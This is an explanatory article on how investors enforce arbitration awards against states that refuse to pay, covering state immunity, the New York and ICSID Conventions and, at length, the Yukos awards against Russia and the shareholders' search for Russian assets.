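# Enforcing investment arbitration awards against powerful states that refuse to pay

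## How an investor sues a state, and what winning entitles it to

In investor-state arbitration, a foreign investor brings a claim against a state before a private tribunal, usually under a treaty. The typical claimant is a company whose mine, power plant or licence the host government has taken, cancelled or made worthless, and which does not trust that government's courts to compensate it. The tribunal usually has three members, chosen for that case alone. Its decision, called the award, legally binds the state and normally orders it to pay money. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, counted 1,463 known cases under investment treaties by the end of 2025, more than 400 of them begun since 2020 (*Update on investor–State arbitrations*, 2026).

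An arbitration tribunal can order a government to pay, but it cannot freeze the government's bank accounts or sell its buildings. If the government refuses to pay, the investor has to take the award to courts in countries where the government has assets and ask them to seize those assets. Those courts start from the rule that a foreign state's property is immune from seizure. Collecting the money therefore requires separate proceedings, often in a different country and under different law from the arbitration.

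### From treaty to money in five steps

An investor turns a claim into money in five steps: consent to arbitration, the award, any challenge at the seat, recognition abroad, and execution against property. A dispute over Indian satellite spectrum has gone through most of them, and the English Court of Appeal's judgment in *CC/Devas (Mauritius) Ltd & Others v The Republic of India* (2026) gives its history. In 2005 Devas, an Indian company in which three Mauritian companies had invested, leased spectrum on two satellites from Antrix, a company wholly owned by the Indian government. In 2011 India's cabinet committee on security decided to annul the lease and keep the spectrum for national purposes.

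A tribunal has power over a state only if the state has agreed to arbitrate. States usually consent in advance through a treaty, which contains a standing offer to investors from the other country. An investor accepts the offer by filing a claim. India made such an offer to Mauritian investors in a bilateral investment treaty that came into force in 2000. Bilateral treaties were the basis of 62% of new cases at ICSID, the World Bank's investment arbitration centre, in the year to June 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *ICSID caseload statistics 2026* (2026). Other treaties accounted for 24% and contracts between a state and an investor for 8%. Under ICSID's rules, a state cannot withdraw its consent once the investor has accepted the offer.

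The Mauritian companies filed their claim in 2012 before a tribunal in The Hague. India objected that they had made no "investment" as the treaty defined it, and that the treaty excluded measures protecting essential security from arbitration. The tribunal rejected the first objection and accepted part of the second. It attributed 60% of the annulment decision to security needs and declined to rule on that portion. In 2016 it held that, for the rest of the decision, India had failed to treat the investors fairly and equitably. In 2020 it set compensation at more than €195 million.

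The losing party can next ask the courts of the seat, the country whose courts supervise the arbitration, to set aside (annul) the award. For Devas, the seat is the Netherlands. Courts elsewhere ordinarily cannot annul the award and can only decline to recognise it in their own country, as a US district court explained in a case that HSF Kramer describe. The parties or the tribunal choose the seat, and therefore which courts can annul the award, long before anyone knows who has won.

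Recognition is a court's acceptance that a foreign award is binding in its country, and a creditor needs it in each country where it hopes to collect. In June 2021 an English judge gave the Devas claimants leave to enforce without first hearing from India, as is usual at that stage. India applied the following May to cancel the order, citing sovereign immunity. The High Court chose to try one of the immunity arguments first, and when the Court of Appeal ruled on it in June 2026, fourteen years after the arbitration began, the others still had to be heard.

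A creditor can also lose its rights by waiting. US law allows three years to seek recognition of a foreign award. Two mining companies that won about $50 million from Zimbabwe's state mining corporation in 2014 missed the deadline and tried instead to enforce a Zambian judgment that had recognised the award. They lost in 2025 because the arbitration exception to state immunity covers awards but not foreign judgments about them. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb concluded in *D.C. Circuit Holds That Neither The FSIA's Arbitration Exception Nor Its Waiver…* (2025) that a creditor may need to pay for US recognition even if the debtor has no known property in the US, in case some arrives later.

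A recognised award has roughly the standing of a local court judgment. The last step is execution, the seizure and sale of the state's property to pay the award. A creditor may also seek an attachment, a court order that freezes property to keep it available for execution.

### The New York Convention and the ICSID Convention

An award travels abroad under one of two treaties, and the choice between them affects how many times the investor has to win.

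The New York Convention covers foreign awards of every kind, most of them between private companies. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958), obliges courts to recognise awards and lets them refuse on seven grounds:

- a party lacked legal capacity, or the agreement to arbitrate was invalid;
- the losing party had no proper notice of the case or could not present its side;
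- the award decided matters outside what the parties had agreed to arbitrate;
- the choice of arbitrators or the procedure departed from the parties' agreement or, failing one, from the law of the place of arbitration;
- the award is not yet binding, or the courts of the seat have set it aside or suspended it;
- local law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute;
- recognition would violate local public policy.

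The party resisting the award has to prove any of the first five grounds, while a court can raise the last two by itself. A judges' guide from the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA) explains that the list is exhaustive. It does not include errors of law or generous valuations, so a state that thinks the arbitrators misread the treaty has to present its complaint as one of the listed grounds, most often by claiming that it never agreed to arbitrate. The state can also gain time by applying to set the award aside at the seat. While that application is pending, a court elsewhere may adjourn its own decision on enforcement, though it may order the state to put up security.

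The ICSID Convention keeps national courts out of the review altogether. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *1965 Convention on the Settlement of Investment Disputes Between States and Nationals* (1965), leaves annulment to a committee of three people whom ICSID's chairman appoints. The committee can annul on five grounds: a tribunal not properly constituted, a manifest excess of its powers, corruption of an arbitrator, a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure, or a failure to give reasons. The losing side normally has 120 days to apply. After that, three articles govern what the winner holds:

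- Article 53 makes the award binding and allows no appeal or other remedy outside the Convention.
- Article 54 obliges every member state to recognise the award and to enforce the money it orders as if it were a final judgment of that state's own courts.
- Article 55 leaves each country's law on immunity from execution exactly as it was.

A creditor on this track does not face review by a court of the seat or objections based on public policy. If the losing state does not comply with the award, the investor's home state can also help by taking up the dispute as a claim of its own, which Article 27 bars it from doing while the arbitration runs.

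The process is still slow. In 2015, an ICSID tribunal ordered Zimbabwe to pay about $124 million plus interest to Border Timbers, an investor whose land it had expropriated. Zimbabwe's attempt to annul the award failed in 2018, according to *State immunity and enforcement of ICSID arbitration awards*, by the law firm Fenwick Elliott. The investor registered the award in England in 2021, and Zimbabwe fought the registration up to the UK Supreme Court, which ruled against it in March 2026. Eleven years after the award, the investor had secured recognition in one country and still had to execute the award against Zimbabwe's assets.

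The ICSID Convention helps an investor only if both the debtor state and the country of enforcement belong to it. Russia signed the convention but never ratified it, as the law firm Aceris Law notes. Russia does belong to the New York Convention, so the investors who won the Yukos awards of 2014, for more than $50 billion, have had to seek enforcement under that treaty.

### The two immunities

A state has two protections in a foreign court. Immunity from jurisdiction is its right not to be sued there, and it can stop a creditor at the recognition stage. Immunity from execution is stronger and shields the state's property even after a court has recognised the award. A state that gives up one does not thereby give up the other. Under the UK's *State Immunity Act 1978*, for example, a clause that merely submits a state to the courts' jurisdiction is not consent to the seizure of its property.

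In 2026 courts in England and Australia settled much of how the two conventions affect immunity from jurisdiction. In *Spain v Infrastructure Services Luxembourg* (2026), which also decided the Zimbabwean appeal, the UK Supreme Court held that a state gives up this immunity by joining the ICSID Convention. Article 54 does not use the word "waiver", but the judges reasoned that by promising to enforce awards against every other member, each member accepts that the others will enforce awards against it. They also gave weight to Article 55, which expressly preserves immunity from execution and no other immunity. Courts in Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia and the United States had already read Article 54 the same way.

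The Devas claimants made the same argument about the New York Convention and lost. That treaty obliges courts to enforce awards "in accordance with the rules of procedure of the territory" where the creditor applies, and the Court of Appeal held that those rules include the rules on state immunity. The High Court of Australia, in *CCDM Holdings LLC & Ors v The Republic of India* (2026), had unanimously reached the same result on the same awards in April. Both outcomes are unsurprising because the New York Convention was written mainly for disputes between companies and remains useful even if states keep their immunity under it, whereas the ICSID Convention deals only with disputes to which a state is a party.

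This leaves a New York Convention creditor dependent on national statutes, and the British and American ones both help. Section 9 of the UK Act removes immunity from court proceedings relating to an arbitration if the state agreed in writing to arbitrate the dispute. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act has a similar exception for actions to confirm awards. Because each exception depends on an agreement to arbitrate, a state can deny in court that it made one, even if the tribunal has already rejected that denial. In August 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington held, in the Yukos litigation, that American judges must decide for themselves whether an agreement exists. They defer to the tribunal only on the agreement's scope, such as whether a particular claimant counts as an investor. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects this to add cost and delay, which seems right because an investor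 may have to win the same point before the arbitrators and then again before a judge.

An investor can still defeat India's claim to immunity. Courts in Canada, Singapore and the Netherlands have found that India waived its immunity on other grounds, according to Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeal confirms mere ratification of New York Convention does not…* (2026), and the English court may yet do the same.

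### Which property a creditor may seize

Immunity from execution has one large exception, for commercial property, which is property a state uses for trade rather than government functions. The rationale is that a government renting out offices or shipping oil is acting as a trader and should answer for its debts like one. The American and British statutes both adopt the exception but differ in ways that affect collection.

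Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to the immunity from attachment or execution*, a creditor whose judgment confirms an arbitral award can collect from a foreign state's property. The property must be in the United States, and the state must use it for a commercial activity there, but it need not have any connection to the original dispute. A court may order seizure only after a reasonable time has passed since the judgment, and it can freeze the property before judgment only if the state has explicitly waived its immunity from such a freeze.

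The British test is whether property is "for the time being in use or intended for use for commercial purposes". It is wider in that intended use is enough. In practice the state has an advantage in proving the point, because its ambassador can certify that the property has no commercial use, and a court must accept the certificate unless the creditor proves otherwise. An American company, SerVaas, faced this difficulty when it pursued money that Rafidain Bank owed to Iraq. The UKSC Blog's *Case comment SerVaas Incorporated v Rafidian Bank & Ors* recounts SerVaas's argument that the debts had arisen from ordinary commercial dealings. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the origin of property is irrelevant and that only its present or intended use counts. HSF Kramer's *Supreme Court clarifies commercial purposes exception state immunity* (2012) identifies this as the core of the decision.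 SerVaas got none of the money. Such a creditor has to prove what a foreign government plans to do with its funds, and most of the evidence is in that government's own files.

Some property has additional protection. Embassy premises are immune from execution under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, and the UK Act does not change that. Embassy bank accounts are harder to classify because the money in them pays for stationery and repairs as well as diplomacy. Hazel Fox's *Enforcement Jurisdiction, Foreign State Property and Diplomatic Immunity* illustrates this with a case in which a creditor had attached the account of Colombia's mission in London. The House of Lords released the account in 1984, holding that money for running a mission is not in commercial use merely because some of it goes to shopkeepers.

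An investor cannot seize warships either. The US Act protects property used in connection with a military activity if it is military in character or under military control. The British exception for ships covers only vessels in commercial use.

Central bank property is the best protected of all state assets. In the United States, it is immune if the bank holds it for its own account, according to the statute as CustomsMobile reproduces it, unless the bank or its government has explicitly waived the protection. The UK Act goes further. Under it, a central bank's property never counts as commercial, however the bank uses it, so creditors can reach it only with written consent. In 2005, investors holding an ICSID award of just under $10 million against Kazakhstan tried to enforce it against cash and securities in London in which the country's central bank had an interest, but the High Court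 held the assets immune. Foreign-currency reserves are often a state's largest holding in London or New York, and they are almost impossible for creditors to reach.

### State-owned companies and the alter ego exception

A creditor usually cannot seize the property of state-owned airlines, oil companies, banks and shipping lines, even though many have valuable property abroad and nearly all are clearly commercial. The property belongs to the company, which does not owe the debt, so the obstacle has little to do with immunity. Courts apply the same rule to ordinary businesses, where someone who wins a judgment against a shareholder cannot seize the company's assets.

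The UK Act reflects this by treating an entity as separate from the state if it is distinct from the state's executive organs and can sue and be sued in its own name. Such an entity has little immunity of its own, so a supplier can sue the national airline over an unpaid fuel bill. But the state's creditors cannot collect the state's debts from the airline.

The exception is for an alter ego, a state-owned company so controlled by the state that a court treats its property as the state's own. The US Supreme Court set the test in 1983, in a case about a Cuban state bank known as Bancec. Courts presume that the company is separate from the state unless a creditor shows that the government controls it so extensively that it is merely the government's agent, or that treating it as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. American judges consider five factors: how far the government controls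 the company economically, whether the profits go to the government, how far officials manage its daily affairs, whether the government is the real beneficiary, and whether separateness would let the state enjoy the benefits of US courts while avoiding its obligations there. Congress later wrote these factors into the statute to let victims of terrorism reach a state company's property without proving any of them, but it did not extend this exemption to holders of arbitral awards.

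Ownership alone does not meet the test. In the mining companies' case against Zimbabwe, the creditors made the reverse argument, that the state should be liable for its company's debt. The district court found no alter ego relationship, even though the state held a majority of the shares. English law is at least as strict. In 2012 the Privy Council refused to let a creditor of the Democratic Republic of Congo collect from Gécamines, the state mining company, and said that only extreme circumstances would displace the presumption of separateness. Some creditors succeed. The litigation over the American refiner Citgo began with a finding that Venezuela's state oil company was the state's alter ego.

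### An invented example

Suppose a state owes $1 billion under an award that a court in New York or London has recognised. In that country, the state has a $150 million embassy, an $80 million office block that it leases to law firms and banks, and a central bank account with $2 billion of reserves. Its national airline, a company incorporated at home, has $500 million worth of aircraft at the local airport. On paper, these assets total $2.73 billion, nearly three times the debt.

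The creditor cannot seize the embassy, because it is diplomatic property. It also cannot seize the central bank's reserves. Reserves held in London never count as commercial property, and those in New York are immune as long as the bank holds them for its own account. The creditor could reach the reserves if the state had explicitly waived immunity from execution. A state that is already refusing to pay will not sign such a waiver, so the creditor has to hope it signed one years ago, in a loan agreement or other contract, in terms broad enough to cover this debt.

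The office block is the one clear target. Letting space to tenants is a commercial use in either country, and it does not matter that the building had no part in the original dispute. In London the ambassador might certify that the block serves no commercial purpose, but the leases should disprove this. The rent is a less certain target because, under the *SerVaas* ruling, its commercial origin is irrelevant once tenants have paid it into an account that funds the consulate.

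That leaves the aircraft, which are indisputably commercial but belong to the airline, not the state. To seize them, the creditor has to show that the airline is the state's alter ego, for example with evidence that ministers set its fares or take its cash whenever the treasury runs short. The state does own the shares in the airline, but the company is incorporated there, so the state's own courts would have to order the sale.

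So the creditor can expect to recover $80 million, or eight cents on the dollar. If the alter ego argument succeeds, the figure rises to at most 58 cents, less whatever the airline owes the banks that financed its planes. Even the $80 million depends on timing, because a state that expects the judgment can put the office block up for sale. Unless the state has consented in advance, the creditor cannot use an American prejudgment attachment or an English injunction to stop it.

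## Yukos: from the tax demands to a final award, 2003 to 2025

Yukos was Russia's largest oil company until the state bankrupted it with tax demands and passed most of its assets to state-owned companies. Its majority shareholders began arbitration in 2005 and won awards totaling more than $50 billion in 2014, the largest sum then known in an investment treaty case. Russia spent the next eleven years trying to have the awards set aside in the Netherlands, the seat of the arbitration, and lost its final appeal in October 2025.

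### How Russia dismantled Yukos

The Russian government privatised Yukos mainly through two auctions, in December 1995 and December 1996. A group of businessmen around Mikhail Khodorkovsky won both through companies they controlled, according to the High Court of Justice in *Hulley Enterprises Limited v The Russian Federation* (2026). Menatep, a bank Khodorkovsky had founded, was also involved. Between 1999 and 2001 the group moved its majority stake into three holding companies: Hulley Enterprises and Veteran Petroleum, both registered in Cyprus, and Yukos Universal, registered in the Isle of Man. These three companies later brought the claims against Russia as foreign investors, although they had Russian owners.

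By 2003 Yukos had about 100,000 employees and a market value of more than $33 billion, and it was planning to merge with a rival, Sibneft, according to Charalampidou's *Yukos Universal Limited (Isle of Man) v The Russian Federation*. Khodorkovsky, the chief executive of Yukos, supported opposition parties. At a recorded Kremlin meeting that February, President Vladimir Putin told him that Yukos had had tax problems. The authorities arrested Khodorkovsky's associate Platon Lebedev in July and Khodorkovsky himself in October. In May 2005 a court sentenced each of them to nine years in prison on charges that included fraud and tax evasion, and a later trial lengthened their terms.

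From December 2003 the tax ministry reassessed Yukos for the years 2000 to 2004 and demanded about $24.2 billion in taxes, interest and fines. The ministry objected to trading companies that Yukos had set up in Russian regions with low tax rates. These companies bought oil cheaply from Yukos's production subsidiaries and sold it on, so most of the profit arose where the tax was low. Officials concluded that the traders were shams because they did no business in the regions where they were registered, Yukos affiliates kept their books, and they all had accounts at the same few banks. The ministry therefore treated Yukos as the real owner of the oil and held it liable for the tax. A Moscow appeal court upheld the assessment for 2000 in November 2004.

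More than half of the total, $13.6 billion, was value-added tax (VAT) on exported oil, including interest and fines. This part is hard to explain as a response to tax avoidance, because Russia charges VAT at the same rate in every region and does not charge it on exports, so the traders had saved no VAT by registering where they did. The traders had also filed the returns needed to claim this relief on exports. But once officials decided that Yukos was the true exporter, they denied it the relief because the returns were in the traders' names.

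To collect the debt, the state auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, the main production company, on 19 December 2004. It announced the sale exactly one month ahead, the shortest notice Russian law allowed. In the preceding months, officials had threatened to withdraw the company's licences and sent it large tax bills of its own, which made it less attractive to bidders. Yukos also tried to deter bidders with a restraining order from a court in Texas and a full-page advertisement in the *Financial Times*. Baikal Finance Group, a newly formed company, bought Yuganskneftegaz for $9.37 billion, and the state-owned oil company Rosneft quickly bought Baikal.

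Yukos could not pay the rest. The French bank Société Générale petitioned to have Yukos declared bankrupt over an unpaid loan, and a Russian court did so on 4 August 2006. Rosneft and another state company, Gazprom, acquired nearly everything that was left. Yukos ceased to exist on 21 November 2007.

### Whether Russia had agreed to arbitrate

The shareholders based their claims on the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. Article 26 lets an investor take a member state to arbitration. Russia signed the treaty in December 1994 but never ratified it, so it denied that it had accepted Article 26.

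States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, following it from signature while they decide whether to ratify it. Article 45(1) commits every signatory of the Energy Charter Treaty to do this, but only "to the extent that such provisional application is not inconsistent with" its constitution, laws or regulations. Whether Russia owed $50 billion depended largely on how judges and arbitrators read that clause.

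Russia argued that a signatory applies each provision of the treaty only if that provision is consistent with its domestic law. It said the arbitration provisions were inconsistent with Russian law because that law did not let private arbitrators decide disputes about taxation and other acts of public authority.

The shareholders read the clause to mean that the whole treaty applies as long as a country's law permits provisional application as such. Russian law does permit it, so on their reading Russia was bound by the whole treaty, including Article 26.

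The tribunal adopted the shareholders' reading in an interim award of November 2009, calling provisional application a matter of "all-or-nothing", as IISD's *Yukos v. Russia* reports. An earlier tribunal had read the article the same way in a case against Georgia, according to Mondaq's *Tribunal in Yukos Case Holds Russia Is Bound by Energy Charter Treaty*. There is a good practical reason for this reading, because if Russia were right, a signatory could accept investments for years and then, once a dispute arose, discover a domestic rule that released it from arbitration. The wording is a problem, though, because drafters who meant all or nothing would more naturally have written "if" than "to the extent".

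The shareholders lost on one point. Article 45(2) lets a signatory opt out of provisional application by making a declaration, and Russia had made none. But the tribunal held that Russia did not need a declaration to rely on the exception in Article 45(1), as *Arbitrations in the Energy Sector* (2012) explains.

In August 2009, with the arbitration already under way, Russia gave notice that it would not ratify the Energy Charter Treaty. The notice ended the treaty's provisional application in Russia on 18 October 2009, but came too late to affect the case. The treaty continues to protect investments made in Russia before that date for another twenty years.

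Russia also objected that the claimants were shell companies through which Russians were suing their own country. The tribunal replied that the treaty protects any company organised under the law of a member state, whoever owns it. Many investment treaties define investors similarly, so a wealthy national who expects trouble at home can gain treaty protection by holding assets through a foreign company that a treaty covers.

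### The finding of expropriation

The three arbitrators ruled unanimously for the shareholders on 18 July 2014, according to *Final Awards Issued in 3 Arbitrations Between Former Shareholders of Yukos* (2014), a notice from the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which administered the cases.

Russia had never formally nationalised Yukos, but Article 13 of the treaty also covers measures with an equivalent effect. The tribunal concluded that the state's main aim had been to bankrupt the company and take its assets, not to collect tax. It gave particular weight to the VAT charged on exports and the sale of Yuganskneftegaz for far less than it was worth. It found that without these, Yukos could have paid all the other tax claims, whether or not they were justified.

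Article 13 allows a state to expropriate if it acts in the public interest, without discrimination, with due process and with prompt compensation. The tribunal doubted that destroying Russia's largest taxpayer was in the public interest. It found that Russian courts had done what the executive wanted, and noted that the shareholders had received no compensation. It did not decide whether Russia had discriminated, because the other failures were enough to establish a breach.

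Russia's best textual defence was Article 21, which excludes "taxation measures" from much of the treaty. The tribunal held that this exclusion covers only good-faith taxation. It added that even if the exclusion applied, the same article restores protection where a tax measure amounts to expropriation.

### The shareholders' own conduct

Russia listed 28 instances of alleged illegality by the shareholders and the people behind them, and argued that claimants with "unclean hands" lose the treaty's protection. The tribunal found no such general principle in international law. It then considered whether the claims would still fail if the treaty protected only investments made lawfully.

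The most serious allegation was that Khodorkovsky's group had acquired Yukos corruptly in the auctions of 1995 and 1996. The tribunal agreed with Russia that it should examine the whole series of transactions behind an investment, not just the last one. But it held that the auctions were too remote from the share purchases that the three claimants made from 1999 onwards, which it found to be legal. Other people had taken part in the auctions, before the claimants existed. This is probably the weakest part of the tribunal's reasoning, because those same people controlled the claimants at the time of the purchases. The tribunal found the auctions irrelevant, so it did not decide whether they had been corrupt.

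Russia did better on tax. The tribunal found that Yukos had abused the rules in at least two low-tax towns, Lesnoy and Trekhgorny, where its trading operations were partly a sham. It found no evidence of fraud in Mordovia, the region where Yukos had used such arrangements most. It also thought Yukos had misused a tax treaty between Russia and Cyprus. Lebedev had run the relevant business from Moscow, and Hulley appeared to have declared falsely that its dividends had no connection with activities in Russia.

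These abuses had given the government a pretext for its campaign, so the tribunal held the shareholders partly responsible for their loss and cut their damages by 25%. It chose the percentage it considered fair rather than using a formula. Earlier tribunals had made cuts of 25% and 50%. Sadowski points out in *Yukos and Contributory Fault* that the cut reduced the award against Russia by $16.7 billion.

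### How the tribunal reached $50 billion

The damages had two main parts: the value of the shares and the dividends that the shareholders would have received if Yukos had survived.

The claimants offered eight valuations of Yukos's shares as of November 2007, ranging from $74 billion to $129 billion. Russia offered none of its own, but its expert, James Dow, corrected what he saw as errors in the claimants' figures. The tribunal adopted one of his corrected figures, which came from the comparable companies method of estimating a company's value from the market prices of similar businesses. By this method, all of Yukos's shares would have been worth $61.08 billion in November 2007. To update that figure, the tribunal adjusted it in proportion to an index of Russian oil and gas shares, which had fallen from 267.8 to an average of 186.9 in the first half of 2014.

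The claimants' expert had calculated dividends of $67.2 billion for 2004 to mid-2014, which Dow's corrections reduced to $49.3 billion. The tribunal lowered the figure to $45 billion, reasoning that the state would probably have raised taxes on a private Yukos and that the people in control might have diverted some of the profits offshore. Simple interest at 3.389% a year, the average yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds, brought the total to $51.98 billion.

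| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| All Yukos shares, November 2007 | 61.08 |
| The same shares, mid-2014 (61.08 × 186.9 ÷ 267.8) | 42.63 |
| Lost dividends with interest | 51.98 |
| Loss to all shareholders (42.63 + 51.98) | 94.61 |
| The claimants' share, about 70.5% | 66.69 |
| Reduction of 25% | −16.67 |
| Damages awarded | 50.02 |

The claimants held 61% of the shares that Yukos had issued. Their share of the loss was higher, at 70.5%, because Yukos had owned some of its own shares and the tribunal left those out. It divided the $50,020,867,798 according to their holdings:

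- Hulley received $39,971,834,360.
- Veteran Petroleum received $8,203,032,751.
- Yukos Universal received $1,846,000,687.

The choice of valuation date affected the sum more than any other step. The tribunal found that the expropriation took place on 19 December 2004, the day of the Yuganskneftegaz auction. Valued at that date, the claimants' loss came to just under $22 billion, including interest up to 2014. But the tribunal held that the victim of an unlawful expropriation may choose to have its loss valued at the date of the award, which tripled the sum. This rule is meant to prevent a state from profiting from a rise in the value of what it took illegally. Even so, more than half of the final figure is dividends from a company that had not existed for most of the period, and the tribunal set their amount largely at its own discretion.

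Russia also had to pay about $60 million towards the claimants' legal fees. It had 180 days to pay before interest began, compounding annually. By October 2025 the debt had grown to more than $65 billion.

### Eleven years in the Dutch courts

Russia applied to the District Court of The Hague in November 2014 to set the awards aside, and won on 20 April 2016. The court preferred Russia's reading of Article 45 and compared Article 26 with Russian law. It found that Russian law allowed arbitration of civil disputes but not of disputes about the state's use of its public powers, such as taxation. It therefore held that Russia had never validly agreed to arbitrate and that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction.

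The Hague Court of Appeal restored the awards on 18 February 2020, adopting an interpretation between the two that the parties had proposed. A signatory could exclude part of the treaty from provisional application only if its law prohibited the provisional application of that type of provision, not merely because the provision differed from domestic law. Russian law contained no such prohibition, so Article 26 applied. The court also found that Article 26 did not conflict with Russian law in any case. This interpretation seems better than the tribunal's because it gives the words "to the extent" a meaning without letting a state escape arbitration by pointing to any inconsistent domestic rule.

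The Court of Appeal also rejected Russia's arguments about the shareholders' conduct. It assumed that the auctions had been corrupt and that some of the bribes had been paid later, but agreed with the tribunal that the link to the claimants' own investment was too weak. Russia complained that the tribunal had wrongly cleared Yukos of tax fraud in Mordovia and other regions. The court replied that Russia had misunderstood the award, because the tribunal had only found no evidence of such fraud in a very large record.

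On 5 November 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld all of these conclusions, which settled the question of jurisdiction in the Netherlands. Swedish courts had ruled for Russia in 2013 and 2016 against two other groups of Yukos shareholders, RosInvestCo and the claimants in Renta 4, as *Ending International Investment Agreements* records. Those investors had sued under Soviet-era bilateral treaties with much narrower arbitration clauses. The tribunals in both cases had found, like the one in The Hague, that Russia expropriated Yukos, but the courts decided that Russia had not consented to arbitrate that question.

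The Supreme Court did reopen one part of the case. During the appeal, Russia had accused the shareholders of deceiving the tribunal itself, and in 2018 the Court of Appeal had refused on procedural grounds to consider this. The Supreme Court held that the refusal was wrong and sent the question to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Russia made three accusations there:

- The shareholders had falsely stated that Khodorkovsky and his associates neither owned nor controlled the claimants.
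- They had withheld documents about that control, including a shareholders' agreement from April 2000.
- They had secretly paid a witness, Andrei Illarionov, a former economic adviser to Putin.

The Amsterdam court rejected all three on 20 February 2024, mainly because Russia had waited too long. Russia had evidence of the allegedly false statements by 2015 or 2016, while the case was still before the District Court, and should have raised the fraud then. The court added that the accusations would have failed anyway, because an award is set aside for fraud only if the arbitrators might plausibly have decided differently had they known the truth. The documents concerned control of the claimants, which had not affected the tribunal's decision. Illarionov's evidence mattered so little that the result would have been the same without it, and the court thought that knowing about the payments would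 not have changed the result either.

The finding of delay is less convincing for the payments than for the statements. The High Court of Justice observed that nothing in the Amsterdam judgment suggests Russia knew about the payments while the District Court was hearing the case. The Amsterdam court seems to have reasoned that because Russia knew of one part of the alleged fraud, it should have raised the whole subject. The Amsterdam court's answer on the payments therefore depends mainly on its view that they made no difference.

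Russia appealed again, and the Supreme Court dismissed the appeal on 17 October 2025 without examining the alleged fraud. *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling* (Wilts, 2025) explains that, under Dutch procedural law, Russia could not appeal the finding that it had raised the fraud argument too late. Russia's remaining complaints raised no question important for the development of the law. The court also rejected an argument that the proceedings should stop because two of the claimants had moved from Cyprus to the Isle of Man in 2023. Even the shareholders' lawyers describe the dismissal as mainly procedural, in *Dutch Supreme Court brings Yukos saga to an end* (Meerdink, 2025).

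The awards are now final in the Netherlands, although neither the tribunal nor the Dutch courts decided whether Khodorkovsky's group bought Yukos corruptly. Russia has raised that allegation again, along with the payments to Illarionov, to oppose enforcement in England.

### The Strasbourg judgment

Yukos itself had complained to the European Court of Human Rights in 2004, and that case left Russia with a second debt. Russia argued that the arbitration was barred because the two cases overlapped. The tribunal disagreed because the parties and legal claims were different.

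The Strasbourg court took a milder view of Russia's conduct. In 2011 it held that most of the tax assessments had been a legitimate and proportionate way to secure payment, and it did not accept that Russia had acted for political reasons. But it found that Yukos had been given too little time to prepare its defence in the first tax case, and that some of the penalties for 2000 and 2001 were unlawful because they depended on a retroactive change to the time limits. It also found that Russia had enforced the debts too fast and charged an excessive collection fee. On 31 July 2014, thirteen days after the arbitration awards, the court ordered Russia to pay about €1.87 billion to everyone who had held Yukos shares when the company was liquidated.

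That was roughly a twentieth of what the arbitrators had awarded the majority shareholders alone. The amounts differed mostly because the Strasbourg court compensated for the unlawful penalties and the excessive fee, while the arbitrators compensated for the loss of the company.

Russia refused to pay this smaller sum too. In January 2017 its Constitutional Court ruled that payment would violate the Russian constitution, reasoning in part that the money would go to the owners of a company that had evaded taxes on a huge scale. Russia was then a member of the Council of Europe, which set up the Strasbourg court, and was bound by treaty to obey the court's judgments. It had still not paid when it left the Council in 2022.

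The shareholders cannot seize Russian property on the strength of the Strasbourg judgment. Only the Council's member governments supervise payment, and they can do little beyond political pressure. The arbitral awards are more useful because their holders can ask national courts to enforce them under the New York Convention. Tim Osborne heads GML, the holding company that represents the former majority shareholders. After the final Dutch ruling, he promised to pursue Russian state assets around the world until Russia had paid in full, according to the Associated Press' *Dutch Supreme Court rejects Russia's final appeal in $50B Yukos case*.

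## Yukos: the search for Russian assets, 2014 to 2026

Russia paid nothing on the awards of July 2014. The shareholders sued in Washington in November 2014, before the 180-day deadline had passed, and in London on 30 January 2015. In June 2015 they froze Russian property in Belgium and France. Their most important success abroad came only in March 2026, when an English judge allowed them to enforce the damages, and Russia has appealed. The debt is now more than $66 billion, and no seizure has noticeably reduced it.

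### The freezes of 2015 in Belgium and France

In June 2015 Belgian bailiffs served freezing orders on dozens of banks, companies and other institutions that might hold Russian money. In France the shareholders froze accounts at about forty banks, along with eight or nine buildings. At the time, a creditor with an enforceable award could freeze assets in either country before the state could contest the freeze. The bailiff notified the bank, the bank blocked the account, and the state had to ask a judge to release it.

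This was fast but indiscriminate. The Belgian orders froze the accounts of Russian diplomatic missions. Russia summoned the Belgian ambassador and threatened to treat Belgian property the same way, and the missions regained access to their accounts within days.

In France the shareholders also froze about $300 million that Arianespace, the European rocket company, owed to the Russian space agency Roscosmos. This was plainly commercial money, but Roscosmos could say that the debt to the shareholders was Russia's, not its own. A French court released the money in April 2016.

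That same month the District Court of The Hague set the awards aside, which left the shareholders without a basis for their claim in most countries until the Dutch appeal court restored the awards in 2020. A Brussels court lifted the Belgian freezes in June 2017. Unlike most courts, French courts sometimes enforce an annulled award, on the theory that an international award does not belong to the legal system of its seat, but the shareholders are not known to have recovered anything there.

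### The laws that followed

By the time the Dutch appeal court restored the awards, Belgium and France had made it harder to seize a foreign state's property. The Belgian parliament acted within weeks of the freezes, with a law dated 23 August 2015. France included similar rules in Sapin II, an anti-corruption statute of December 2016.

Both laws require a creditor to get a judge's permission before it freezes anything. The judge can give permission in three situations:

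- the state has expressly consented to the seizure;
- the state has set the property aside to pay the claim;
- the state uses the property, or intends to use it, for something other than non-commercial public purposes.

For the third, France also requires the property to have a link with the entity that the creditor sued, which makes it harder to collect a ministry's debt from the assets of a state agency. For diplomatic property, French law requires an express and specific waiver, so a general clause in a loan agreement is not enough. The Belgian law originally required a specific waiver for every kind of property. Creditors challenged it, and in April 2017 the Belgian Constitutional Court removed that requirement except for diplomatic property.

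The three situations resemble the rules on immunity from execution that courts already applied, and they follow a 2004 United Nations convention that has not yet come into force. The biggest change was in timing. Creditors could previously freeze a wide range of assets and establish afterwards which ones they could seize. They can still apply without warning the state, but they now need evidence of how it uses a particular account before they can freeze that account, and the bank will not volunteer this information.

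The governments wanted to avoid the diplomatic quarrel that follows when an investor seizes a foreign state's property on their territory. Belgium had no stake in whether the Yukos shareholders recovered their losses, but it had an embassy in Moscow that Russia could retaliate against.

### Vodka trademarks in the Netherlands

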